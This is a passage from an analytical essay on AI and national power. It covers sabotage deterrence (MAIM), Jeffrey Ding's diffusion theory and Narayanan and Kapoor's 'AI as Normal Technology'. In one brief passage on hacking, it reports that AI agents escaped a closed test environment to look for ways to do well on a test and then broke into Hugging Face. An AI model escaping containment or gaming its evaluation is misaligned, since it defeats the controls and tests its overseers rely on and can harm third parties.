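This is why Hendrycks and Khoja do not want states to protect their projects too heavily. But Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want much better protection against Chinese theft, and that protection would also keep out many saboteurs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further by recommending that the United States commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. A government that took this advice would be trying to deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

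### How an attack might escalate

A state that threatens sabotage has to consider how its victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr do not find the threat of a large attack credible either, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

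Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They expect others to accept this view, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also expect a state to begin with small attacks and leave time to negotiate. But Arnold describes how that time could disappear if each side believes the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, because each then has a reason to attack first.

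The dispute over Taiwan adds to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

Delaney also estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will sabotage American development and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance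 that all three steps occur.

These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they have a worrying implication that the total doesn't show. The first two alone give a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage. In two-fifths of those cases, or about 17 per cent overall, the United States does not back down, and two nuclear powers are in open conflict over AI. The total is also sensitive to the guesses, rising to 39 per cent if each is ten percentage points higher and falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower.

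The United States could instead try to make China less afraid. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how it might promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival. Such a promise is hard to believe, because a country with overwhelming power could break it and face few consequences, and a later government might want to. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, for example, would not be reassured. Patell and Guest reply that the promise may not have to be fully convincing. Rivals are also unsure whether AI can bring such dominance and whether the United States is about to get it, so a modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

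### If superintelligence arrives gradually

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, no single moment would force a state to attack or submit, so MAIM would lose its trigger. It would also lose much of its justification, because no single project would threaten a rival's survival. The more likely dangers would be separate ones, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or a terrorist with a new pathogen, and bombing another country's data centres would prevent few of them.

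Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also invest enough to avoid falling far behind and strengthen its networks and public services. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, likewise rely on resilience to deter conflict, and they do not want to slow American progress.

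But continuous progress can be fast. The hyperbolic curve in the previous section has no jumps, yet most of the gap between leader and follower opens in the last few months. A government that waited for an obvious gap would have very little time to respond. Mazarr's case therefore depends on progress being slow as well as continuous, or on practical obstacles that stop a late surge in capability from turning quickly into power.

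Governments' beliefs may matter as much as how fast AI improves. MAIM works only if the rival shares the lead-centric view strongly enough to risk a war over it. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think the application and diffusion of AI matter as much as the capability of the best models. If Chinese leaders agree, they have little reason to attack an American data centre, and American leaders have little reason to expect an attack. Mazarr adds that this could change if either side came to believe it was about to suffer a strategic defeat.

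## Why might spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case that using a technology widely matters more to a country's power than inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new technologies through their whole economies, regardless of who invented them. The book has attracted attention from Microsoft and from Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed it in *Asia Policy* under the title *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replied there.

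### Two theories of technology and power

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the standard account among scholars of international relations. In that account, a breakthrough creates a few new industries that grow very fast. The country whose firms dominate innovation in them earns monopoly profits, and this growth lets it overtake its rivals.

His alternative is general-purpose technology diffusion theory. General-purpose technologies such as electricity keep improving for a long time and work best when combined with other inventions. A country can rarely keep all the innovation in such a technology to itself. Most of the benefit comes from higher productivity in many ordinary industries, so the country that adopts the technology most widely gains most.

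In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding compares AI with electric cars to show what makes a technology general. Advances in AI are changing electric cars, but the reverse isn't happening. He therefore doubts that China's strength in electric vehicles will do much for its long-run economic position.

Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) compares the two theories in terms close to these:

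| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology has most effect | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later, after a gradual spread |
| How a country gets ahead | It monopolises innovation | It adopts the technology faster and more widely than its rivals |
| Where growth comes from | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
| Institutions that matter | Advanced research and the training of exceptional scientists | Schools, colleges and technical associations that train many engineers |

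Ding calls the institutions in the last cell "skill infrastructure". They ease the shortage of people who can install and adapt a new technology. They also pass information between the firms that make it and the firms that use it, so that each side knows what the other needs.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding compares the theories in three periods. He looks at how soon a technology raised productivity, whether a country gained from monopoly or from wide use, and how many industries benefited.

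Cotton textiles were the obvious leading sector of Britain's industrial revolution, which ran from roughly 1780 to 1840. Inventors produced the spinning jenny and the water frame, two machines for spinning thread, in the 1760s, but productivity and industrial output did not begin to climb steeply until decades later. Ding attributes this growth to the spread of machinery and the factory system across many industries. Britain was also good at training ordinary mechanics. Mechanics' institutes held night lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

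The delay is weaker evidence than it looks. An industry that makes up 2 per cent of an economy and grows by 10 per cent a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth, so even a true leading sector could take decades to show up in national figures. The breadth of the gains is a better test, but it also requires some judgement. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), the doctoral thesis behind the book, lists iron as a candidate under both theories, because it was a fast-growing industry and also the material from which other industries built their machines.

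During the second industrial revolution (1870 to 1914), Germany had celebrated scientists and led the world in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let factories in many trades make goods in large numbers without fitting each piece by hand. American firms also applied basic chemical processes across many industries. A review for the IMF (2024) notes that inventors had an electrical generator by 1871, but most of industry did not electrify until decades later.

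Ding thinks the decisive skill in this period was average mechanical engineering, which American institutions taught to many people. The comparison with Germany is good evidence that dominating a new industry is not enough to make a country the economic leader. It is less clear how much of the American rise came from diffusion, because the United States also had a larger home market and more natural resources.

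In the third case, the expected change did not happen. In the 1980s Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many Americans feared it would overtake them. Instead, its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s, while the United States pulled further ahead in the use of computers. American universities had trained a large base of software engineers and computer scientists.

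Ding's best evidence is a comparison of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, in Japan and the United States. Japanese growth kept pace with American growth in sectors that produced information technology but fell far behind in sectors that used it intensively. This is the pattern one would expect if Japan's weakness was diffusion.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was too small. He also blames a complacent political culture that put off economic reform. Ding replies that Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total output at 71 per cent. These figures cannot come from the same measure. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so 85 per cent of American output per person would make Japan's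 total only about 43 per cent of America's. The 71 per cent figure presumably uses market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was very strong.

Kang is therefore probably right that Japan was a weaker challenger than it seemed, so the absence of a power transition counts less against leading-sector theory. But population does not explain why Japanese productivity kept up in the sectors that made computers and fell behind in the sectors that used them. That contrast supports Ding's argument whether or not Japan could ever have overtaken the United States.

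Ding also considers two rival explanations in each period. One is that countries innovate because they face outside threats. The other is that different kinds of capitalism suit different kinds of innovation. He concludes that diffusion explains the cases better.

Three revolutions are very few cases, so Ding also runs a statistical test on a much broader sample of countries. He examines the relation between software engineering training and computerisation to see whether his theory holds outside the great powers. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, regards the book's quantitative evidence as support for its thesis. However, the test covers only the link between skills and diffusion, so it cannot establish that diffusion turns a country into a great power. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a country with many computers has more reason to train software engineers.

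### Measuring diffusion capacity in China

In September 2023 Ding applied the theory to China in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) defines diffusion capacity as a state's ability to spread and adopt innovations across its economy. Innovation capacity is the ability to produce them first. Ding says a country strong in innovation but weak in diffusion has a "diffusion deficit", and he expects its rise to falter.

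He has some evidence that this distinction helps to predict growth. He cites an estimate that 93 per cent of the productivity gains in high-income countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. Another study found that measures of how widely information about new products circulated tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patents did. His historical example is the Soviet Union, which produced impressive inventions but lacked market institutions to spread them. But the Soviet economy had so many other problems that it is hard to isolate the effect of this one.

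To measure China's deficit, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. He sorted some of its indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion, and averaged each country's world rankings within each group. The quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms counted towards innovation, while links between universities and businesses counted towards diffusion. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, about two places behind the United States at 11.9. Its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, about twenty places behind the United States at 26.9.

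The United States also ranked 15 places lower in diffusion than in innovation, so China is not the only country with such a drop. Part of the drop may come from the choice of indicators. A large country has more universities and companies to draw its best three from, which helps both countries in the innovation ranking but not in the diffusion ranking. Still, China's drop of 33 places is more than twice that of the United States.

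Other figures in the testimony support the same conclusion. In 2018, more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Ding also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He prefers this count to the total number of computer science graduates because many graduates may have had poor training. All these figures predate ChatGPT, and a country can train engineers and move firms to the cloud within a few years.

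Some analysts agree with Ding that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, but disagree with him about who is ahead. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, because industrial policy has brought AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding thinks central direction works for some technologies, such as high-speed rail, but he expects it to work badly for a general-purpose technology like AI, which small and medium-sized businesses have to adopt for their own commercial reasons. Ports and power grids are run by large organisations that a government can direct, so progress there does not contradict him, but wide and productive use of AI by small Chinese firms would.

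His judgement of Chinese innovation now looks less accurate. In 2023 he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". ChinaTalk's recent estimate is six to seven months. They misjudged the frontier, but the short gap fits his broader theory because it is further evidence that one country cannot keep such a technology to itself for long.

### What a diffusion strategy would include

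RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar reasoning to American policy. It criticises national security officials for preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence that they expect to end within a few years, and proposes a national strategy for what it calls an "AI diffusion marathon".

Ding told the Senate that the American government is too quick to fund research whenever it considers a technology strategic. He would put more money into community colleges that train AI workers, and into technology centres and field services that help small businesses adopt AI. He also wants Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it from 1972 to 1995, to get more balanced estimates of Chinese strength. He does not think fear of China is a reason to avoid regulating AI.

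In his reply in *Asia Policy* he adds that the United States should keep admitting Chinese students, who enlarge its pool of AI engineers. He praises the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking, provided the government carries them out in full.

He criticises export controls on AI chips, which he sees as an attempt to monopolise innovation. But someone could accept his theory and still support the controls, because they also slow diffusion. He himself testified that a shortage of advanced chips is an obstacle for Chinese developers.

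Drezner doubts that politicians will follow such advice. If a new technology takes decades to have an effect, the leaders who prepare for it will have left office by then. Ding acknowledges another difficulty, that the benefits are spread across many firms and workers, while help for a leading industry goes to a smaller group. He suggests that decentralised systems of science and education may cope better. He also says that leaders can at least learn from research what to avoid, and that it is their job to put a difficult finding into practice.

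### Can anyone apply the theory in advance?

Drezner's more serious complaint is that the theory works only in hindsight. A government has to know which technology is general-purpose before it can train people to use it. If green energy turned out to have wider uses than AI, the country would need different skills.

Ding answers that researchers can estimate early how general a technology is. One method is to collect the patents that use the technology's vocabulary and count how many technical fields they cover. This would help to distinguish AI from a narrower invention. But patents record what inventors hope to do, and a technology can appear in many of them before many firms find it worth buying.

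Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a similar problem about institutions. They want Ding to specify which kinds of training lead to successful diffusion, rather than leave readers to infer it from the outcome. Ding concedes that he has not done so. He writes that the form of training has changed from night lectures for mechanics to university degrees in computer science, and only its function has stayed the same. That is a reasonable reading of history, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because in any country that did well, a historian can probably find some institution that widened technical skills.

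The timing is also open to interpretation. Suppose AI needs twenty years to have its main economic effect. That effect is due in 2032 if we count from the 2012 advances in neural networks, or in 2042 if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The difference matters to a government planning to train a generation of engineers. The end point is just as hard to define. Victor Seow, the historian among the reviewers, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. He warns that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice, and that people tend to overstate them.

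### A technology that does its own engineering

Steam engines and machine tools could not train the people who worked with them. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different, because it might replace workers so quickly that its self-replication drives its spread. Ding's reply does not address this question, which may matter more for his theory than any of the others.

Diffusion was slow in his cases partly because engineers were scarce. If AI systems can do engineering work, a small firm can rent skills it once had to wait for colleges to produce. Diffusion would then depend less on a country's supply of average engineers and more on its access to good models and the chips to run them. Some of the advantage would move back to the countries that build those models and chips.

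How much AI could speed up its own adoption depends on what causes the delay. If an industry needs twenty years to reorganise around AI, and a shortage of engineers accounts for twelve of those years, AI that could do the engineers' work would cut the wait to eight years. That is still sixteen times as long as a six-month frontier lead. If AI could remove nearly all the obstacles, the wait might shrink to a year or less, and a six-month lead would matter a great deal.

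The historical cases are also weak evidence against the main argument for a frontier lead. Leading-sector theorists expect a country to grow rich from monopoly profits in a new industry. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect AI to speed up AI research, which would widen a lead even without such profits. The historical cases lack this feature, since neither German chemicals nor Japanese electronics could take over the work of the scientists who developed them.

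Ding told the senators that his findings concern economic growth and have less bearing on military power, where he accepts that putting innovation first may be right. But he thinks new technologies spread slowly through armies too. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe studied the military effects of electricity and argued that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly and after a delay, to the benefit of armies with a strong industrial base. They expect the same of AI. That is more plausible for drones, which have to be manufactured in large numbers, than for cyberattacks.

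## Why might AI spread slowly even if it improves fast?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think most of what slows the spread of a new technology lies outside the technology itself. An AI system that can do engineering work might spread faster than steam or electricity did, but they doubt it would spread much faster. They give their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

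"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. It predicts that people will stay in control of AI and that its main economic effects will take decades, even if models improve very quickly. If this is right, a frontier lead of a few months adds little to a country's economic strength, because every country still faces years of slow work to adopt AI. The paper cites Ding's point that countries differ greatly in how well they do this work.

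### Four stages between a model and the economy

Developers first find a new method, and companies then build applications with it. People and firms adopt the applications, and diffusion follows as organisations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank with the same title as the essay, uses software to illustrate the stages:

| Stage | Example | What limits the speed | What measures progress |
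|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models, which learn from text | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas | Benchmarks, or standard tests |
| Applications | A code editor with AI built in | Models that do well in tests are unreliable in real use | Studies of how much a product helps professionals |
| Adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
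| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations, laws and customs have to change | Economic statistics |

A high benchmark score is evidence about the first stage only. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but practising law involves different work from answering exam questions.

Safety concerns limit how quickly AI is adopted where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, an American hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting that a doctor had already noticed the problem.

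Errors like this are hard to find in a complex model. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier helped compile a list of about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

Safety also limits how fast AI can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect better data. But a car that is still learning can kill someone, so developers had to expand driving cautiously in each round, and the process took more than two decades.

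Even in work where no lives are at risk, much knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. When customers pay late, an accounts clerk may know which ones always do and which are late for the first time and probably in trouble. AI cannot learn this from the internet. It has to learn it on the job, often separately in each organisation, because privacy rules and commercial secrecy keep firms from pooling what they know.

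### Forty years to electrify the factory

Before electricity, one huge steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through gears and belts. When electric power became available, owners replaced the engine with an electric power source but left everything else as it was, so they saved little. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics.

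The gains from electricity came when factory owners realised that it could carry power wherever they needed it. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, as on an assembly line, instead of around a central shaft. This required new buildings, new ways of training and hiring, and more freedom for workers to make decisions. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment, and a better generator would not have helped them work out the layout.

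In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference, Narayanan compares those first owners with companies that expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for workers. He thinks reorganising work around AI will also take decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

AI may take less than forty years to spread through office work, though. A factory owner had to wait for expensive buildings and machines to wear out, while a law firm can change its procedures without rebuilding its offices. The factory comparison is better evidence that there will be a delay than of how long it will last.

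### Many users, few hours

A survey found that in August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most of them used it rarely, so it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. That corresponds to a gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points in labour productivity, the output per hour of work.

Each end of that range is a quarter of the matching share of hours (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and 3.5 × 0.25 = 0.875), so the calculation assumes that AI makes an assisted hour 25 per cent more productive. If AI had assisted with 40 per cent of work hours at the same rate, productivity would have risen by 10 per cent, at least eleven times as much. These figures are for 2024, so they don't measure how much people use AI now, but they show how AI can have many users and only a small economic effect.

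The survey also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. It reached 40 per cent of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while computers reached 20 per cent within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people used each. They think AI adoption may even have been slower if measured by use.

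*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the computer the wrong comparison for AI and instead suggests smartphones, search engines and social media, which became popular within years. It adds that a survey of adults leaves out the AI that companies build into their own systems. The second point is stronger, because automated use could raise output without any worker reporting it. Smartphones are a less useful comparison for national power, because people could start using them without their employers changing anything.

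In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave another example in a guide to AI as Normal Technology, published in their newsletter of the same name. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically, and use rose sharply. The example supports their distinction between offering a technology and people using it, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption quickly by redesigning the product.

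### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and harms come mainly from how people use it, so they want governments to concentrate on use. They put resilience ahead of nonproliferation, partly because they think nonproliferation is nearly impossible to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper. To stop such models from spreading, a government would have to monitor more and more data centres and persuade other governments to do the same, while criminals ignored its licensing rules.

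Another weakness of safeguards inside the models is that a request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether the user is advertising shoes or trying to steal passwords. Email filters and browser warnings work better because they can stop the fraud no matter how the criminal wrote the message.

Restrictions can also create single points of failure. If only a few approved companies supply models, thousands of applications will depend on each model, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit every application that uses it. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. A thief who leaked one company's model could defeat the restrictions in a day, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences ready.

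They recommend building resilience through measures such as early-warning systems, duties to report AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools for people who defend computer networks. They think these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour open-weight models and competition between developers, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Their support for open weights and competition therefore depends on their forecast, and a government that took superintelligence seriously could reject those policies while still accepting the resilience measures.

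### Would countries race anyway?

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect an AI arms race between countries, in which competitors deploy ever more powerful AI without enough oversight. Companies have often raced like this when other people suffered the consequences of accidents, as in the early steamboat and meatpacking industries, and regulation can stop them by making them bear those consequences. A country that puts unsafe AI into its hospitals mostly harms its own patients, so it has less to gain from carelessness. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

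However, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, and they treat cyberattacks on other countries as a separate problem of misuse. These are large exclusions in a debate about national power, since Aschenbrenner's argument ends with a military victory and MAIM is meant to prevent one. Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason to doubt that governments will compete to use AI recklessly in hospitals or banks, but that reason has little bearing on whether governments will compete to build weapons. They note that American talk of a race with China is mostly about developing models, which is also where a race is easiest to see.

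In his July talk, Narayanan rejected the idea that the first country to reach AGI would reap the economic rewards, arguing that no single level of capability produces them. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades if people made them reliable, connected them to existing systems and changed the rules that keep them out.

### Could AI agents do the reorganising?

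An AI agent might be able to redesign an office by studying a firm's records and writing new procedures, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. An entrepreneur could also build a new company around agents, with no old habits to change, and take customers from firms that adapt slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that electricity is the wrong precedent, because earlier technologies helped people think and AI can do the thinking. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035.

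In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the idea that capable agents will simply replace workers. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. A software engineer finds out what customers need, writes and corrects the code, then tests it, fits it into the customer's systems and answers for it if it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI speeds up only the execution, and that better models alone will not speed up the other two stages. Software is a useful test because few regulations hold AI back there.

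Narayanan estimates that the middle part was perhaps a third of the work. If AI eliminated that third and left the rest unchanged, an engineer could finish each project in two-thirds of the time and complete 1.5 times as many. That gain is large, but far smaller than the tenfold increase some people expect.

The estimate depends on the other two-thirds of the work taking as long as it does now. A person may always have to take responsibility for a product, because customers and courts want someone to hold accountable. Testing and maintenance seem easier for a better agent to take over. If AI also halved the time spent on everything besides coding, the engineer could complete three times as many projects.

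Unreliability is one reason AI might spread slowly even as its accuracy improves. Suppose one agent handles seven out of ten types of invoice perfectly and always fails on the other three. A firm can give it those seven types without checking its work. If another agent fails on 30 per cent of invoices at random, someone has to check every one. Both agents would score 70 per cent on the benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined. The team also measured reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen sharply.

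The critique uses the history of chess to challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in people. For years, teams of humans and computers could beat the best computers playing alone, but from about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called chess unusual because it rewards fast calculation and most work does not. The critique's better example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. Speed does not seem to explain that gap, so people may be further from the limits of what is possible than Narayanan and Kapoor assume. But turning a discovery about proteins into a drug also takes clinical trials, which AlphaFold did not run.

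The two views of national power differ most directly on recursive self-improvement. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of the argument for slow economic change. He adds that if AI begins to improve itself, the first country to achieve this might gain a lasting advantage in global power. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens. They still think most obstacles would remain, because an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan's example is medicine, where trials can take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of patients.

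Clinical trials are slow because they involve human bodies. An AI system that looks for weaknesses in software can test its ideas on a copy of the program within seconds. The limits on how fast AI spreads are therefore strongest in medicine, law and manufacturing, and weakest in computer attacks, where a frontier lead could matter soonest.

### Attackers do not have to wait

Thompson also thought the dangers of AI in hacking and biology might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some models. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They concede that an attacker can do damage without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. Their reasons for expecting slow economic change therefore do not apply to misuse, where their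 argument depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

They judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens those who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification should be. They consider chip export controls a modest measure and accept that reasonable people can disagree about using them to preserve a lead. But they think such controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because models that anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best.

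They argue that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, has no comparable physical bottleneck. This is only partly true, because few companies supply the chips, so a government can slow a rival's training of a frontier model by restricting chip sales. But once someone publishes a model's parameters, others can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Chip restrictions may therefore protect a lead for a time without preventing misuse.

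Their main precedent for hacking is a set of tools that automatically search programs for flaws. These tools have long outperformed unaided humans and are free for anyone to use, and they became mainly defensive because software makers could run them on their own products. The makers of Firefox had a similar advantage when they used Mythos to repair their browser. But the older tools only find flaws, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 also broke in. Mounk says in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that the agents had escaped from a closed test environment to look for ways to do well on the test. The harm came during testing, before any customer had adopted the system, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the authors' guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI and not when they develop it.

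Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended. Their own theory implies that the problem is worse than they acknowledge, because better defence also has to spread through slow organisations. Suppose a hospital starts replacing its vulnerable systems when defenders get a powerful model, and needs two years to finish. If attackers get the model four months after defenders do, the hospital is exposed for twenty months. A restriction that delayed attackers by another six months would cut this to fourteen, while a programme that helped the hospital finish in one year would cut it to eight.

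They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and think any months gained should be used to strengthen defences. For biological attacks, they recommend that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and that governments track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They say governments have done little of this because resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. Narayanan was still defending the wider thesis in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), but the part about safety depends on governments becoming much better at routine work they have neglected for years.

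## Which observations would tell the two views apart?

An observation helps to decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose someone finds the lead-centric and diffusion-centric views equally plausible. If an event has a 60 per cent chance under one view and a 20 per cent chance under the other, seeing it should raise that person's confidence in the first view from 50 to 75 per cent. If the event has a 90 per cent chance under both, seeing it should change nothing, and much of the news about AI is like this.

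### Evidence that fits both views

Rising benchmark scores are compatible with both views. Supporters of the lead-centric view expect them, and Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their argument for slow economic effects applies even if progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". When interest in their thesis surged after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, they wrote in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

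Benchmarks are also an unreliable measure of what AI can do in real work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores can overstate usefulness. Scores can also understate usefulness, such as when a capable agent fails because it can't pass a website's test for human users.

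A lead that stays at a few months also fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor can attribute it to easy copying, while Aschenbrenner or Amodei can answer that a large gap will open only when AI takes over AI research.

Adoption figures can test the two views only if people agree beforehand which kinds of use count. The two sides already disagree about how fast AI is spreading. People often cite the 100 million users that ChatGPT gained in about two months as evidence of rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that these were curious early users, and that the total had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. They also mention an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year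 before.

Developments inside AI companies should be more revealing. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI systems that do AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways such automation could develop. It could explode, with each improvement speeding up the next. It could fizzle because the difficulty of finding advances grows faster than AI's ability to find them. A few tasks that AI cannot do could hold everything else back. Or progress could keep creating tasks that only people can do.

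These paths can look the same at first. If AI did half of the research instantly, research would go twice as fast, and if it did three-quarters, research would go four times as fast. Observers would see this acceleration whether AI's share later reached 100 per cent or stopped at 80 per cent, where research could go at most five times as fast.

Even full automation of AI research would not settle the matter. Suppose each doubling of capability also doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it will take three-quarters as long, and progress will accelerate. If it needs three times as much, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow.

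Toner and colleagues also found that each side could explain away results that didn't fit its view. If a model has trouble with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress may see a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress may blame the software that connects the model to the computer and expect the trouble to disappear once developers improve it. The workshop concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance.

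### What both camps expect before 2030

At the workshop, Kapoor, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Thomas Larsen looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Larsen wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. It is an April 2025 scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon build superintelligence. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and revised it with Kapoor, Larsen, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Asterisk published it in November 2025.

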